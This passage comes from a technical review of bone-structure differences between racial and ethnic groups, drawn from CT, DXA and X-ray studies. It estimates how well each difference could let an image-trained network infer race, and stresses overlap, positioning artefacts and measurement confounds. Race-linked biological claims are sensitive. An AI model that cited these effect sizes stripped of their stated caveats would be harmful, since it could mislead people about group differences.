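| Radius: total area, mm² | 151 (22) | 156 (18) | 140 (18) | 0.24 | −0.55 |
| Radius: cortical thickness, mm | 3.2 (0.4) | 3.7 (0.4) | 3.0 (0.4) | 1.25 | −0.50 |
| Radius: cortical density, mg/cm³ | 1,212 (31) | 1,224 (29) | 1,217 (31) | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Radius: moment of inertia, mm⁴ | 1,679 (455) | 1,840 (387) | 1,417 (330) | 0.38 | −0.66 |
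| Radius: strength index, mm³ | 336 (63) | 396 (59) | 321 (54) | 0.99 | −0.25 |
| Tibia: total area, mm² | 477 (53) | 515 (58) | 453 (47) | 0.68 | −0.48 |
| Tibia: cortical thickness, mm | 5.9 (0.8) | 6.2 (0.7) | 5.5 (0.6) | 0.40 | −0.57 |
| Tibia: cortical density, mg/cm³ | 1,173 (39) | 1,226 (20) | 1,213 (26) | 1.71 | 1.19 |
| Tibia: moment of inertia, mm⁴ | 16,843 (3,625) | 19,735 (4,307) | 15,103 (3,020) | 0.73 | −0.52 |
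| Tibia: strength index, mm³ | 1,628 (466) | 1,156 (386) | 1,140 (386) | −1.10 | −1.14 |

After adjustment for age, weight and height, moment of inertia at the radius was 14% higher in Black men than in White men, and at the tibia it was 21% higher. The unadjusted differences were 10% and 17%, smaller partly because the Black men were 2 cm shorter on average.

Most of this advantage comes from width, even at the radius, where the difference in thickness is more obvious. Judging by the areas, Black men's radius was only 0.2 mm wider. By the tube formula, the extra width alone would raise the moment of inertia by 7%, and the smaller marrow cavity would raise it by 3%. Black men's tibias were about 1 mm wider.

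A round tube with each group's average areas has a moment of inertia within about 1% of the value the study reports. For each bone, the areas, thicknesses and moments of inertia in the table therefore all follow from the sizes of the outer boundary and the marrow cavity, so they are not separate cues.

South Asian men had thinner cortices than White men in both shafts, even after adjustment for body size. After adjustment, the two groups' shafts were about the same width and their moments of inertia did not differ significantly. South Asian men also had less dense spongy bone near the ankle (d = −0.50).

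The stress strain index estimates bone strength using both density and the distance of bone from the centre. Black men's tibias were wider and denser than White men's, so their index should have been higher. After adjustment, it was 29% lower at the tibia but 20% higher at the radius. The researchers were surprised, and suggested that the index is unreliable for comparing populations whose bones differ in shape.

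A problem with the data or the analysis is at least as likely. The Black and South Asian men had almost the same average index and an identical standard deviation (386.0), even though the Black men's moment of inertia was 31% higher. In *Volumetric bone mineral density (vBMD), bone structure, and structural geometry*, Jammy, Boudreau and colleagues (2018) found that a version of the same index, measured at a nearby point on the tibia, was 23% higher in Afro-Caribbean men from Tobago than in White Americans.

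The difference in tibial cortical density needs similar caution, although it has the largest d in the table (1.71, equivalent to an AUC of 0.89). As with the index, the White men differ from both other groups, mainly at the tibia. The authors suggest that White men's cortices may be more porous. Jammy and colleagues also found denser cortices in Tobago men, but no difference between White Americans and men from rural South India. Only the result for Black men therefore has independent support.

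For cortical thickness at the radius, a d of 1.25 gives an AUC of 0.81, higher than for hip or spine density. But the published averages are rounded to a tenth of a millimetre, so the true d could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.7, and the small number of Black men adds an uncertainty of about 0.3 in either direction. Measurement error matters little, because repeat scans of cortical area at the radius differed by at most 2.4%, compared with a spread of 13% among White men.

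### Black and White adults in other CT studies

Other studies have also found a thicker cortex at the radius, but not in the shaft of the tibia. Jammy and colleagues compared 828 men from Tobago, whose four grandparents all had African ancestry, to 1,148 White Americans. In *Elderly Caribbean Hispanic men have lower tibial stiffness and failure load*, Agarwal, Rawal and colleagues (2025) used second-generation HR-pQCT to scan 63 Black, 90 White and 102 Caribbean Hispanic men aged 65 or over in northern Manhattan.

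| Site | Study | Black minus White cortical thickness, mm | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius, shaft | Manchester | +0.5 | 1.25 |
| Radius, shaft | Jammy and colleagues (adjusted) | +0.20 | About 0.4 |
| Radius, near the wrist | Agarwal and colleagues | +0.07 | 0.31 |
| Tibia, shaft | Manchester | +0.3 | 0.40 |
| Tibia, shaft | Jammy and colleagues (adjusted) | −0.23 | −0.3 |
| Tibia, shaft | Agarwal and colleagues | −0.17 | −0.19 |
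| Tibia, near the ankle | Agarwal and colleagues | +0.11 | 0.37 |

The Tobago men's tibias were nevertheless stronger by the index, because they were wider. Their inner circumference averaged 46 mm, compared with 39.7 mm in White Americans. With the cortex added, their outer diameter works out to about 1.5 mm larger than that of the White Americans.

Hip CT shows clearer differences in density than in size. *Race and ethnic variation in proximal femur structure and BMD* (2008) compared 3,305 men aged 65 or over in MrOS, an American study of fractures in older men. After adjustment for age, height and body mass index, the femoral neck had a similar volume in every group. In Black and Asian men, the cortex made up a 6% larger share of that volume than in White men, overall density was 6–10% higher, and the spongy bone was 33–36% denser. The cortex in the shaft of the thigh bone was also 5%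 thicker in both groups. The density of spongy bone in the hip varies much more between individuals, so the larger group difference does not necessarily make it a better way to tell which group a person belongs to.

*Race and Sex Differences in Bone Mineral Density and Geometry at the Femur* used CT on 333 Black and 1,104 White Americans and also found denser bone in the Black participants. It found no difference in the area of the femoral neck, whereas the national DXA survey found narrower necks in Black Americans. *Sex and race related differences in cross sectional geometry and bone density* found that the middle of the thigh bone was larger in older Black women than in White women, but found no racial difference in its density.

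Which group has denser spongy bone depends on the site. In Agarwal and colleagues' sample, it was less dense near the ankle in Black men than in White men (d = −0.78), the opposite of the MrOS result at the hip. Bone size also varied by site in Durdin and colleagues' study of South African adolescents, where White teenagers had larger radius shafts and Black teenagers had larger tibia shafts.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated bone strength by finite element analysis. The software treats each bone voxel as a small elastic block, simulates squeezing the bone by up to 1% of its length, and estimates the load at which the bone would fail. Failure load did not differ significantly between Black and White men at any site. Near the ankle, the Black men's better cortices offset their sparser lattice. At the tibial shaft, Caribbean Hispanic men had thinner cortices than White men (d = −0.84)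 and an 11% lower failure load (d = −0.74). *Skeletal Microstructure in Caribbean Hispanic Women*, an earlier study from the same group, found that Hispanic women's cortices at the wrist were 10% thicker than White women's, so a result for one bone and sex does not carry over to others.

Adjusting for education and income removed all significant differences at the wrist, as well as those between Hispanic and White men near the ankle. Differences at the tibial shaft remained. Living conditions may therefore matter, but the data give little basis for separating the effect of income from that of ethnic group, because only 4% of the Hispanic men had a household income of at least $50,000, compared with 72% of the White men.

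### Smaller bones with thicker walls in Chinese women

*Application of High-Resolution Skeletal Imaging* (Walker, McMahon and colleagues, 2009) compared 31 Chinese-American and 32 White premenopausal women. DXA showed no significant difference at the spine, hip or forearm, but HR-pQCT showed several large differences at the wrist.

| Measurement at the wrist | Chinese-American, mean (SD) | White, mean (SD) | d |
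|---|---|---|---|
| Total bone area, mm² | 197 (34) | 232 (33) | −1.04 |
| Cortical thickness, mm | 0.98 (0.16) | 0.80 (0.14) | 1.20 |
| Cortical density, mg/cm³ | 963 (46) | 915 (42) | 1.09 |
| Density of spongy bone, mg/cm³ | 168 (41) | 137 (33) | 0.83 |
| Trabecular thickness, mm | 0.075 (0.013) | 0.062 (0.009) | 1.16 |

With so few women, each d has a margin of error of about 0.5 either way. A larger study suggests that Walker and colleagues' estimate of the difference in cortical thickness is too high. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2009), in *Differences in macro- and microarchitecture of the appendicular skeleton*, scanned 61 Chinese and 111 White women aged 18–45. The Chinese women's radius was 14.3% smaller in area, close to the 15% in Walker and colleagues' sample, but the cortex was only 8.8% thicker, compared with 22% in the smaller study. If thickness varied as much between women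 as it did in that study, 8.8% corresponds to a d of about 0.5.

DXA can miss this pattern because it measures areal density, which is roughly volumetric density times bone depth. In Wang and colleagues' data, the cross-sectional area was 14.3% smaller, which means the bone was about 7% narrower and shallower, and overall volumetric density was 10.3% higher. These differences nearly cancel, so areal density would be about 2% higher.

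The group with smaller bones has thicker cortices, and two differences in opposite directions can together separate groups well. If area and thickness are uncorrelated within each group, Walker and colleagues' figures give a combined D of 1.59 and an AUC of 0.87. Wang and colleagues' percentages, combined with the spreads from Walker and colleagues, give about 1.1 and 0.78.

The position of the slice may account for some of the difference. First-generation HR-pQCT usually scanned at a fixed distance from the joint. In a shorter forearm, that point is proportionally further from the wrist, so the slice crosses narrower bone with a thicker cortex. Agarwal and colleagues avoided this by placing the slice at a percentage of limb length. When Walker and colleagues adjusted for covariates, the areas at the wrist became similar but the cortical differences remained significant.

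Studies of older women conflict. *Premenopausal and postmenopausal differences in bone microstructure* (2013) found that the whole bone at the wrist was 19% stiffer in Chinese-American than in White women before menopause and 12% stiffer after it, after adjustment for age, height and weight. An Australian study, *Dimorphism in axial and appendicular dimensions* (2019), found no such advantage at advanced ages, and suggested that greater bone loss or differences between generations might explain this. According to Durdin and colleagues' summary of the Australian study, postmenopausal Chinese women had thinner cortices and lower stiffness at the wrist than White women.

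At the hip, *Volumetric bone mineral density at the spine and hip* (2011) found denser cortices in Chinese-American women than in White women. A CT comparison that Durdin and colleagues cite found wider femoral necks in Beijing women than in White women in Perth, so Chinese women may not always have smaller bones than White women.

### What an ordinary X-ray could show

Detectors for ordinary radiography typically have pixels of 0.1–0.2 mm. Researchers often shrink the images before training a network. An image 40 cm wide that is reduced to 320 pixels across has pixels of 1.25 mm. The table compares some of the group differences with both pixel sizes.

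| Difference between group averages | Millimetres | Pixels of 0.15 mm | Pixels of 1.25 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the tibial shaft, Black and White men | 1.0 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Cortex of the radial shaft, Black and White men | 0.5 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Cortex of the tibial shaft, South Asian and White men | 0.4 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Cortex at the wrist, Chinese-American and White women | 0.18 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Trabecular thickness at the wrist, Chinese-American and White women | 0.013 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

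A pixel only partly covered by bone is an intermediate grey, so software can locate a sharp edge to a fraction of a pixel, especially by averaging along a shaft. A full-resolution radiograph of the forearm could therefore reveal the thicker cortex at the radius. But even a perfect measurement would distinguish the groups no better than CT does, with an AUC of about 0.81.

Positioning is a bigger problem for width. If a shin bone has an oval cross-section of 24 by 28 mm, turning the leg 30 degrees from the narrowest view widens the bone's shadow by 1.1 mm, more than the average difference between Black and White men in Manchester. With the tube 100 cm from the detector, moving the bone from 5 to 7 cm above the detector adds another 0.6 mm. The same move changes the apparent thickness of a 3.2 mm cortex by only 0.07 mm.

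Magnification does not change the share of a bone's width that is cortex. Based on the Manchester cross-sectional areas, the two walls of cortex in the radius together make up about 46% of its width in White men, 51% in Black men and 44% in South Asian men.

Brightness is much less informative than these outlines. A beam through the middle of the radius crosses both walls, so a cortex 0.5 mm thicker replaces 1 mm of marrow with bone. With the attenuation coefficients given earlier, this adds 0.04 to the total attenuation, as much as 2 mm of extra muscle would. The denser cortex in Black men's tibias, the largest difference in the Manchester table, would look the same as a thicker one.

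The trabecular lattice is visible on a sharp radiograph only as a texture. The wrist has about 1.4 trabeculae per millimetre, or one every 0.7 mm, so pixels must be no larger than about 0.35 mm to record the pattern. Ordinary detectors meet this limit, but the pattern is lost in an image with 1.25 mm pixels. Even in a sharp image, about 20 layers of trabeculae overlap along each line through the wrist, so a program might detect a difference in the combined texture but could not measure the thickness of single trabeculae, which researchers try to measure with HR-pQCT.

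Hand X-rays include the end of the radius that HR-pQCT scans, so the findings in Chinese women apply fairly directly to hand X-rays. Chest X-rays show none of the sites in these studies. Using DXA, the Manchester team found higher areal density over the whole body in Black men than in White men (d = 0.58). This suggests that the difference is not confined to the limbs, but it does not show whether the ribs or collarbones have thicker cortices. If a collarbone with a 2 mm cortex differed in the same proportion as the radius, the difference in thickness would be 0.3 mm, a quarter of a pixel in the reduced picture.

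## Measurements taken on ordinary radiographs

The networks are trained on ordinary radiographs, so measurements on these images are the most direct evidence of which differences in bone shape a network could detect. A person or a program marks points on the image, such as the centre of the ball of the hip joint, and software calculates the distances and angles between them. Magnification changes distances but not angles or ratios, while turning or tilting the patient can change all three.

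### How much of the hip socket covers the ball

Arthritis researchers measure hips because the shape of the joint may affect how it wears. One common measurement is the lateral centre-edge angle. The researcher draws two lines from the centre of the ball, one straight up and the other to the outer edge of the socket's roof. A wider angle between the lines means that the socket covers more of the ball.

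Edwards, Leyland and colleagues (2020), in *Differences between race and sex in measures of hip morphology*, compared 875 hips on X-rays from three studies. The participants were White women in Chingford, London; Black and White Americans in Johnston County, North Carolina; and Chinese men and women in Beijing. All were aged 45–75 and had no visible hip arthritis. The people who took the measurements did not know which study or racial group an image came from.

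The paper gives standard errors, not standard deviations, and counts most people twice, once for each hip. The standard deviation would be the standard error times the square root of the number of hips if a person's two hips were unrelated, and smaller by a factor of √2 if they were identical. The table therefore gives a range for each d, relative to White women from North Carolina. Pelvic width, the distance between the edges of the two sockets, has a single d because each person has only one pelvic width.

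| Measurement, women | White, North Carolina | Black, North Carolina | Chinese, Beijing | d, Black | d, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre-edge angle | 31.4° | 31.9° | 23.6° | 0.1 | −0.9 to −1.3 |
| Socket depth, mm | 33.9 | 34.6 | 29.5 | 0.2 | −1.2 to −1.7 |
| Socket depth ÷ width | 0.543 | 0.559 | 0.513 | 0.3 to 0.4 | −0.5 to −0.7 |
| Diameter of the ball, mm | 55.2 | 54.5 | 50.3 | −0.1 to −0.2 | −1.1 to −1.6 |
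| Femoral neck width, mm | 36.5 | 37.5 | 32.6 | 0.2 to 0.3 | −1.1 to −1.6 |
| Angle between neck and shaft | 129.8° | 132.7° | 128.5° | 0.4 to 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Pelvic width, mm | 150.9 | 143.2 | 136.7 | −0.7 | −1.5 |

The differences between Chinese and White women are among the largest in any comparison of living people so far. Those between Black and White women, whose X-rays came from a single study in one county, are mostly small, except for pelvic width, which was also lower in Black men than in White men (d = −0.66). A d of −0.7 gives an AUC of 0.69.

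Raveendran, Stiller and colleagues, in *Population-based prevalence of multiple radiographically-defined hip morphologies*, examined a larger sample of 2,596 people from the same county, 31% of them Black. Shallow hip sockets and misshapen balls showed no consistent trend by race. Only protrusio, a socket so deep that it bulges into the pelvis, was more common in Black participants. A feature this rare can't distinguish many people by race. If 10% of one group and 5% of another had it, the AUC would be 0.525, because in most pairs of one person from each group, neither would have it.

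The large difference in socket coverage between Chinese and White women almost disappears in a much bigger study. *Comparison between UK Biobank and Shanghai Changfeng* (Zheng, Frysz and colleagues, 2023) compared 5,924 people from a district of Shanghai with about 39,000 White participants in UK Biobank, a British health study. The hip images came from DXA scanners, not ordinary X-rays, but both studies used the same type of scanner, and the same software placed 85 points around each hip. The centre-edge angle averaged 35.0° (SD 7.1) in Shanghai women and 35.5° (SD 7.0) in White women, a d of −0.07. Among men, d was 0.03.

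UK Biobank also included 65 Chinese women, who averaged 32.2° (SD 6.7), a d of −0.48 relative to White women in the same study. Zheng and colleagues cite two smaller studies, one using ordinary X-rays and one using CT, that found shallow sockets more common in Chinese people. The direction of the difference is therefore probably right, but its size could be anywhere from negligible to more than one standard deviation.

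Rates of "dysplasia", meaning too shallow a socket, are not reliable evidence of a difference between populations, because studies define it differently. *The Epidemiology and Demographics of Hip Dysplasia* notes that studies have used cutoffs of 20°, 22.5°, 25° and 30° for the same angle. If the angle is normally distributed, with the average and spread of White women in UK Biobank, 1.3% of them fall below 20°, 7% below 25° and 22% below 30°. Two studies using cutoffs of 20° and 30° could therefore report rates that differ about sixteenfold for identical populations.

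### When the study site looks like a population difference

The two groups of White women in Edwards and colleagues' data also differed greatly in alpha angle, which measures how far around its edge the ball stays circular before the bone bulges outward. A larger angle means a less round ball. The angle averaged 75.8° in London and 52.1° in North Carolina, a difference (d of 0.9–1.3) as large as the one in socket coverage between Chinese and White women.

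This is more likely to be a measurement problem than a real difference between two White populations, which is how Edwards and colleagues present it. White women in UK Biobank, who are also mostly British, averaged only 44.0° (SD 5.9). The people reading the X-rays agreed only moderately on this angle. The London women were also about 15 years younger than those from North Carolina, but age is an unlikely explanation because the ball would not be expected to be rounder in older women.

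Magnification could account for some of the differences in size. The ball of the hip averaged 55 mm across in White women in North Carolina but 43 mm in UK Biobank, and magnification on the X-ray probably explains most of that difference. With the tube 100 cm from the film, a hip 18 cm above the film looks 3.7% larger than one 15 cm above it. That would add about 1.9 mm to the ball's diameter, while the gap between White and Chinese women was 4.9 mm.

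Body build is unlikely to be the main reason for that gap. The White women in North Carolina had an average body mass index of 28.3, compared with 24.9 in Beijing, so their hips may have lain further from the film. But adjusting for age and body mass index reduced the gap only to 4.6 mm. The effect of any difference between the X-ray tables would remain after this adjustment, because it would apply to heavy and light patients alike.

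Radiographers also positioned the legs differently, turning the feet inward by 15° in North Carolina and by 15–30° in Beijing. If 15° brings the femoral neck parallel to the film, turning the leg another 15° shortens the neck's image by about 3%, or 2 mm. The neck's image was 8.5 mm shorter in Chinese women than in White women, so rotation can explain only part of the difference.

Zheng and colleagues found a possible sign of the same problem, even though their two studies used similar protocols. The Shanghai participants had larger trochanters (the bony bumps where muscles attach to the thigh bone) than White participants. Chinese people scanned in Britain differed from White people in the opposite direction on the shape score that mainly reflects these bumps. Poor inward rotation of the leg makes the trochanters look bigger, so the Shanghai result may reflect how people lay on the scanner.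 The British Chinese sample was small, so chance could also explain the reversal.

Comparing groups within one study removes differences between machines, but not necessarily differences in how people are positioned. In Johnston County, 338 of the 2,596 participants (13%) had a pelvis that was too tilted or rotated on the X-ray, despite a standard procedure. Raveendran and colleagues identified them from the distance between the tailbone and the front of the pelvis, and from the relative widths of the two large holes in the pelvis. These participants were more often Black, male and younger than the other participants. A network could therefore pick up a difference in position that researchers try to exclude when they measure bones.

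### Size and proportions of the thigh bone

The table gives other results from Zheng and colleagues. They adjusted the distances and the ratio, but not the alpha angle, for age, height and weight. Their hip axis ends at the inner edge of the ball instead of the pelvic rim, so it is shorter than the hip axis length in the DXA studies described earlier.

| Measurement | White women, mean (SD) | Shanghai women, mean (SD) | d | White men, mean (SD) | Shanghai men, mean (SD) | d |
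|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hip axis length, mm | 90.9 (3.8) | 88.2 (3.4) | −0.75 | 103.2 (4.3) | 99.3 (3.7) | −0.97 |
| Femoral neck width, mm | 29.0 (1.7) | 28.8 (1.7) | −0.12 | 34.6 (2.1) | 33.7 (1.9) | −0.45 |
| Diameter of the ball, mm | 43.1 (1.8) | 43.5 (1.8) | 0.22 | 49.1 (2.1) | 49.1 (1.9) | 0.00 |
| Ball diameter ÷ neck width | 1.49 (0.07) | 1.51 (0.07) | 0.29 | 1.42 (0.07) | 1.47 (0.07) | 0.71 |
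| Alpha angle | 44.0° (5.9) | 41.8° (4.7) | −0.41 | 52.0° (13.2) | 46.0° (8.1) | −0.55 |

Among men, the ball was the same size in both groups and the neck was slightly narrower in the Shanghai group (d = −0.45), but the ratio of the two separated the groups more clearly (d = 0.71). The ratio is also more trustworthy than the separate widths because magnification doesn't affect it.

Before adjustment, the groups differed much more in height (d = −1.1 in women and −1.4 in men) than in any of these measurements. An X-ray with a known scale shows some of that size difference, so the adjusted figures understate how well hip measurements would distinguish these two groups.

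UK Biobank also gave British ethnic groups the same scans. After the same adjustments, Black and South Asian men both had narrower femoral necks than White men, by a d of 0.71. Compared with White women, necks were narrower by 0.44 in Black women and 0.59 in South Asian women. Black Americans also had narrower necks in the national DXA survey. In the Johnston County X-rays, however, Black women's necks were slightly wider than White women's, though the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

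How researchers choose their patients can also change the result. The Sydney fracture study, *Asian Ethnicity and Femoral Geometry in Atypical Femur Fractures*, measured the thigh bone on X-rays of 163 women and defined ethnicity by country of birth. The marrow cavity below the hip was 14.9 mm wide (SD 3.4) in Asian-born women and 17.6 mm (SD 3.7) in the others (d = −0.78). But 30 of the 35 Asian-born women had an atypical fracture, a type that tends to occur in narrower thigh bones, compared with about half of the other women. Among women with that fracture, the difference was smaller (d = −0.56).

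### Statistical shape models

A list of distances leaves out most of a bone's outline. A statistical shape model describes the whole outline in four steps:

1. A person or a program places the same set of points around the bone in every image.
2. Procrustes analysis, the method used on skulls, removes differences in position, size and rotation.
3. Principal component analysis finds the main ways in which the outlines vary. The first "mode" accounts for as much of the variation as possible, the second for as much as possible of what remains, and so on.
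4. Each bone receives a score on each mode, which shows how far it lies from the average shape in that direction.

Oeding, Champagne and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing deep learning and statistical shape modelling*, point out that this method doesn't require researchers to decide beforehand which features matter. In Zheng and colleagues' model, ten modes accounted for 86% of the variation in hip shape.

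The modes that account for the most variation don't necessarily distinguish two groups. An, Marron and colleagues, in *Novel statistical methodology reveals that hip shape is associated with incident radiographic hip osteoarthritis*, used 60 points on the upper thigh bone in X-rays of 382 hips from Johnston County. Among the 190 hips that later developed arthritis, none of the first four modes separated Black from White participants with an AUC above 0.61. The team then searched for the combination of all the coordinates that best separated the two groups, which raised the AUC to 0.81, equivalent to a D of 1.24.

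The separation was greater than expected by chance. The team tested this by shuffling the race labels at random, which rarely produced as much separation (p = 0.004). The result was similar for hips that stayed free of arthritis (p = 0.006).

Even so, 0.81 is probably too high. An and colleagues do not describe testing the combination on hips other than those used to find it, and with 120 coordinates for 190 hips, the method could easily have fitted chance differences. Sex may also have raised the figure. In the full sample, 75% of the Black participants' hips belonged to women, compared with 58% of the White participants' hips, and the same method separated the sexes with an AUC of 0.89. A formula that partly separated women's hips from men's would therefore have appeared to separate Black participants' hips from White participants' hips.

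The result for sex also shows how much information a bone outline can miss. In *Characterizing hip joint morphology using a multitask deep learning model*, Khosravi, Bukowiec and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on hip X-rays from 400 patients and tested it on 100 others. It identified their sex with an AUC of 1.00. The network had the image of the whole joint, including part of the pelvis and the surrounding soft tissue, so the result doesn't show that the thigh bone alone is enough to identify a person's sex. But a modest AUC from 60 points doesn't limit how well a network can do with the whole image.

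The ankle may differ as much as the hip. Nelson, Golightly and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-sectional associations between variations in ankle shape*, placed 68 points on side-view X-rays of 213 ankles, again from Johnston County. The odds that a participant was White were 4.1 times as high for each one-unit increase in the score for the first mode of shape variation. If one unit is a standard deviation, and the other modes did not affect this estimate, d is about 1.2 and the AUC about 0.81. Given the statistical uncertainty in the odds ratio alone, d could range from 0.9 to 1.5.

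This mode mostly reflected how the bones lined up. In White participants the shin bone tended to sit further forward over the foot, and the navicular, a bone in the arch, sat lower. People stood on the foot during the X-ray, and Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that positioning may have contributed to the difference.

### Knees and bowed thigh bones

Surgeons planning a knee replacement often measure the hip–knee–ankle angle on an X-ray of the whole leg. At 180°, the centres of the three joints lie in a straight line, and at lower values the leg is bowed outward. *Three‐dimensional lower limb alignment in healthy Chinese adults* reports averages of 177.8° (SD 2.3) in men and 179.1° (SD 2.2) in women, a difference of d = 0.58.

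With a standard deviation of 2.3°, an average difference of 1° between populations would give a d of 0.43 and an AUC of 0.62. A 1° difference between two laboratories' methods would have the same effect, which is a realistic concern because the angles of the knee's joint surfaces in the same Chinese study were about 1° lower than in some other studies.

The evidence on whether populations differ in this way is mixed. *Impact of Aging and Knee Osteoarthritis on Lower Limb Alignment and CPAK Classification* cites a 2009 report that bow legs are more common in Japanese than in White people. But the averages it gives for Japanese people range from 88.5° to 95.0° for the lower end of the thigh bone and from 77.2° to 86.4° for the top of the shin bone. These ranges are far wider than the standard deviation of the whole leg's alignment among healthy Chinese adults. *Ethnical Differences in Knee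 Phenotypes Indicate the Need for a More Individualized Approach* describes earlier comparisons of Asian and White people as rare and inconclusive. Some found that the lower end of the thigh bone angled further outward in Asian knees, and others found no difference.

The lower end of the thigh bone is slightly twisted about the bone's long axis. The average twist differs between Asian and White people, but a standard front-view X-ray barely shows the difference. León-Muñoz and colleagues, in *Coronal and axial alignment relationship in Caucasian patients with osteoarthritis of the knee*, cite averages of 6.4° (SD 2.59) in Asian people and 5.5° (SD 2.36) in White people without arthritis, which gives a d of 0.36 and an AUC of 0.60.

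Orthopaedic surgeons commonly describe Asian thigh bones as more bowed, and Abdelaal, Yamamoto and colleagues (2016) note in *Radiological assessment of the femoral bowing in Japanese population* that most implants do not fit the stronger curve. They measured 132 Japanese thigh bones on CT but had no comparison group, so their results can't show how far populations differ. *Coronal plane femoral bowing in Far East Asians* found more sideways bowing in older women than in younger women, but no such difference among men. Comparing elderly East Asian women with younger White women would therefore exaggerate any difference in bowing.

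Rotation of the leg can also make one kind of bowing look like another. If a thigh bone bows forward by 10 mm but not sideways, and the leg is rotated 20° out of position, a front-view X-ray shows a sideways bow of 3.4 mm.

### The face and spine in side view

Orthodontists use side-view X-rays of the head, called cephalograms, to measure how the jaws relate to the skull. A frame holds the patient's head in a fixed position, so magnification and rotation vary less than in most X-rays. The orthodontist compares the angles measured on the X-ray with reference averages, which may be specific to a population.

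Measurements of dry skulls suggest how informative a cephalogram could be. Ousley and colleagues sorted about 80% of Black and White Americans correctly using two distances that compare jaw projection. That accuracy corresponds to a D of 1.7 and an AUC of 0.88 if the two groups are equally large. The landmarks for both distances, including basion on the underside of the skull, lie on the midline, so they appear in profile on a cephalogram. Jaw projection could therefore be a stronger cue than any of the hip measurements above, although other bones partly hide basion, and errors in locating it would reduce the separation between groups.

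Posture is the main difficulty in measuring the lower spine and pelvis. The inward curve of the lower back changes with how a person stands, so comparisons between countries require every site to position people the same way. Surgeons also measure pelvic incidence, the angle between a line perpendicular to the top of the sacrum and a line from there to the hip joints. This angle is nearly fixed in an adult, whatever the posture, but it varies widely between individuals, with a standard deviation of roughly 10°. Even a difference of 5° between two national averages would give an AUC of only 0.64.

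### The hand and bone age

Magnification is a minor problem in hand X-rays because the hand lies directly on the detector. To assess the cortex, researchers measure a metacarpal, one of the long bones of the palm, halfway along its shaft. They subtract the width of the marrow cavity from the width of the bone, then divide by the width of the bone. In the Manchester CT data, a similar ratio for the radius was higher in Black men than in White men. The metacarpals may follow the same pattern, but the CT studies found several differences that appeared in one bone and not in another.

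Hand X-rays also show a child's maturity, or "bone age", which doctors estimate by comparing the X-ray with an atlas of typical hands at each age. The usual atlas, by Greulich and Pyle, is based mostly on White, upper-middle-class children studied in Ohio between 1931 and 1942. In *Agreement between three state-of-the-art deep learning bone age estimation models*, Somasundaram, Ayyala and colleagues (2026) estimated the bone age of 7,189 children aged 2–18 with three neural networks trained to follow this atlas. All the children had come to a Cincinnati hospital after an injury and had normal X-rays.

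All three models overestimated age on average, and did so more for Black than for White children. The hospital's own model overestimated by 5.3 months in the 1,594 Black children and by 2.4 months in the 5,182 White children. To see how well this distinguishes the groups:

1. The paper gives limits of agreement, which contain about 95% of children and extend 1.96 standard deviations to either side of the average. They run from −24.2 to 33.6 months for Black children and from −24.1 to 29.0 months for White children.
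2. These ranges are 57.8 and 53.1 months wide. Dividing by 3.92 gives standard deviations of 14.7 and 13.5 months.
3. The gap of 2.9 months divided by a typical standard deviation of 14.2 gives a d of 0.21.
4. The AUC is Φ(0.21/√2), or 0.56.

| Model | Black children, mean (SD), months | White children, mean (SD), months | d | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cincinnati | 5.3 (14.7) | 2.4 (13.5) | 0.21 | 0.56 |
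| Stanford | 9.3 (14.5) | 6.2 (13.8) | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| MedImageInsight | 6.2 (14.5) | 4.0 (13.9) | 0.16 | 0.54 |

With so many children, the difference is far larger than chance would produce (z is about 7 for the Cincinnati model). But each group's range is more than four years wide, so an individual child's result is of almost no use for inferring race. The difference between the 216 Hispanic children and the non-Hispanic children was larger (d = 0.34–0.40, depending on the model).

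The models' errors explain little of the overlap. On a separate test set, the Cincinnati model differed from experts' bone ages by 4.7 months on average. If these errors follow a bell curve, removing them would raise d only from 0.21 to about 0.23. Most of the spread comes from real differences in how fast children mature, and perhaps from the atlas.

The AUC of 0.56 also assumes that the child's actual age is known. Without it, an early-maturing child of 10 looks like an average child of 11. Bone ages in the whole sample had a standard deviation of about 46 months, so if Black and White children had the same mix of ages, a gap of 2.9 months would give a d of 0.06 and an AUC of 0.52. A network that receives only the X-ray could learn very little about race from maturity unless it also used another sign of age, such as hand size.

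### The bones in a chest X-ray

None of these studies measured the ribs, collarbones, shoulder blades or thoracic spine, so they can't show whether populations differ more or less in those bones than in the hip. *Investigating Gender and Ethnicity Differences in Proximal Humeral Morphology using a Statistical Shape Model* comes closest, because the upper end of the humerus (the upper arm bone) often appears at the edge of a chest X-ray. But it used CT scans of only 84 people. Even if they formed two equal groups, any d would have a margin of error of about ±0.4.

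Positioning would be a larger problem in measuring the chest than in measuring the hips. The ribs rise and change slope as a patient breathes in, and the shoulder blades turn when the arms move. Leaning back changes where the collarbones appear relative to the ribs. Using ratios between bones would correct for overall magnification but not for these movements.

The hip data give a rough idea of how much information a chest X-ray would need to contain to reach an AUC of 0.97. That AUC requires a D of 2.66, while the outline of the upper thigh bone gave at most 1.24 for Black and White Americans. Because the squares of independent distances add up, reaching 2.66 would take five independent bones, each as informative as that outline. A chest X-ray shows 24 ribs and 12 thoracic vertebrae, but neighbouring ribs and vertebrae are much alike, so they provide far fewer than 36 independent cues.

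## Evidence on causes: ancestry, body size, growth and environment

Knowing the cause of a skeletal difference helps predict where it will appear. A difference due to inherited genes should appear wherever the groups' descendants live, but one due to diet, work or income may vanish or reverse in another country, and a network that had learned to rely on it would fail there. Most of the comparisons described so far can't distinguish these explanations. Black and White Americans differ on average in both ancestry and living conditions, so a survey that compares them at one point in time measures the combined effects of both.

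### Ancestry within one labelled group

Admixture studies compare people who share a racial label but differ in ancestry, so the label can't explain any differences in their bones. Researchers genotype each person, estimate the share of their ancestry from each continent, and test whether people with more African ancestry, for example, have denser bones.

Ochs-Balcom, Preus and colleagues (2013), in *Association of DXA-derived Bone Mineral Density and Fat Mass With African Ancestry*, studied 842 Black American women past menopause. Six measures of density, covering the hip, spine and whole body, all rose with African ancestry, with correlations of about 0.1. That sounds negligible, but ancestry varies much less within the group than between Black and White Americans:

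1. Among women from the same region, African ancestry had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points.
2. The average African ancestry of Black and White Americans differs by about 81 points, or roughly seven of these standard deviations.
3. If each one adds 0.1 standard deviations of bone density, the two groups should differ by about 0.7.

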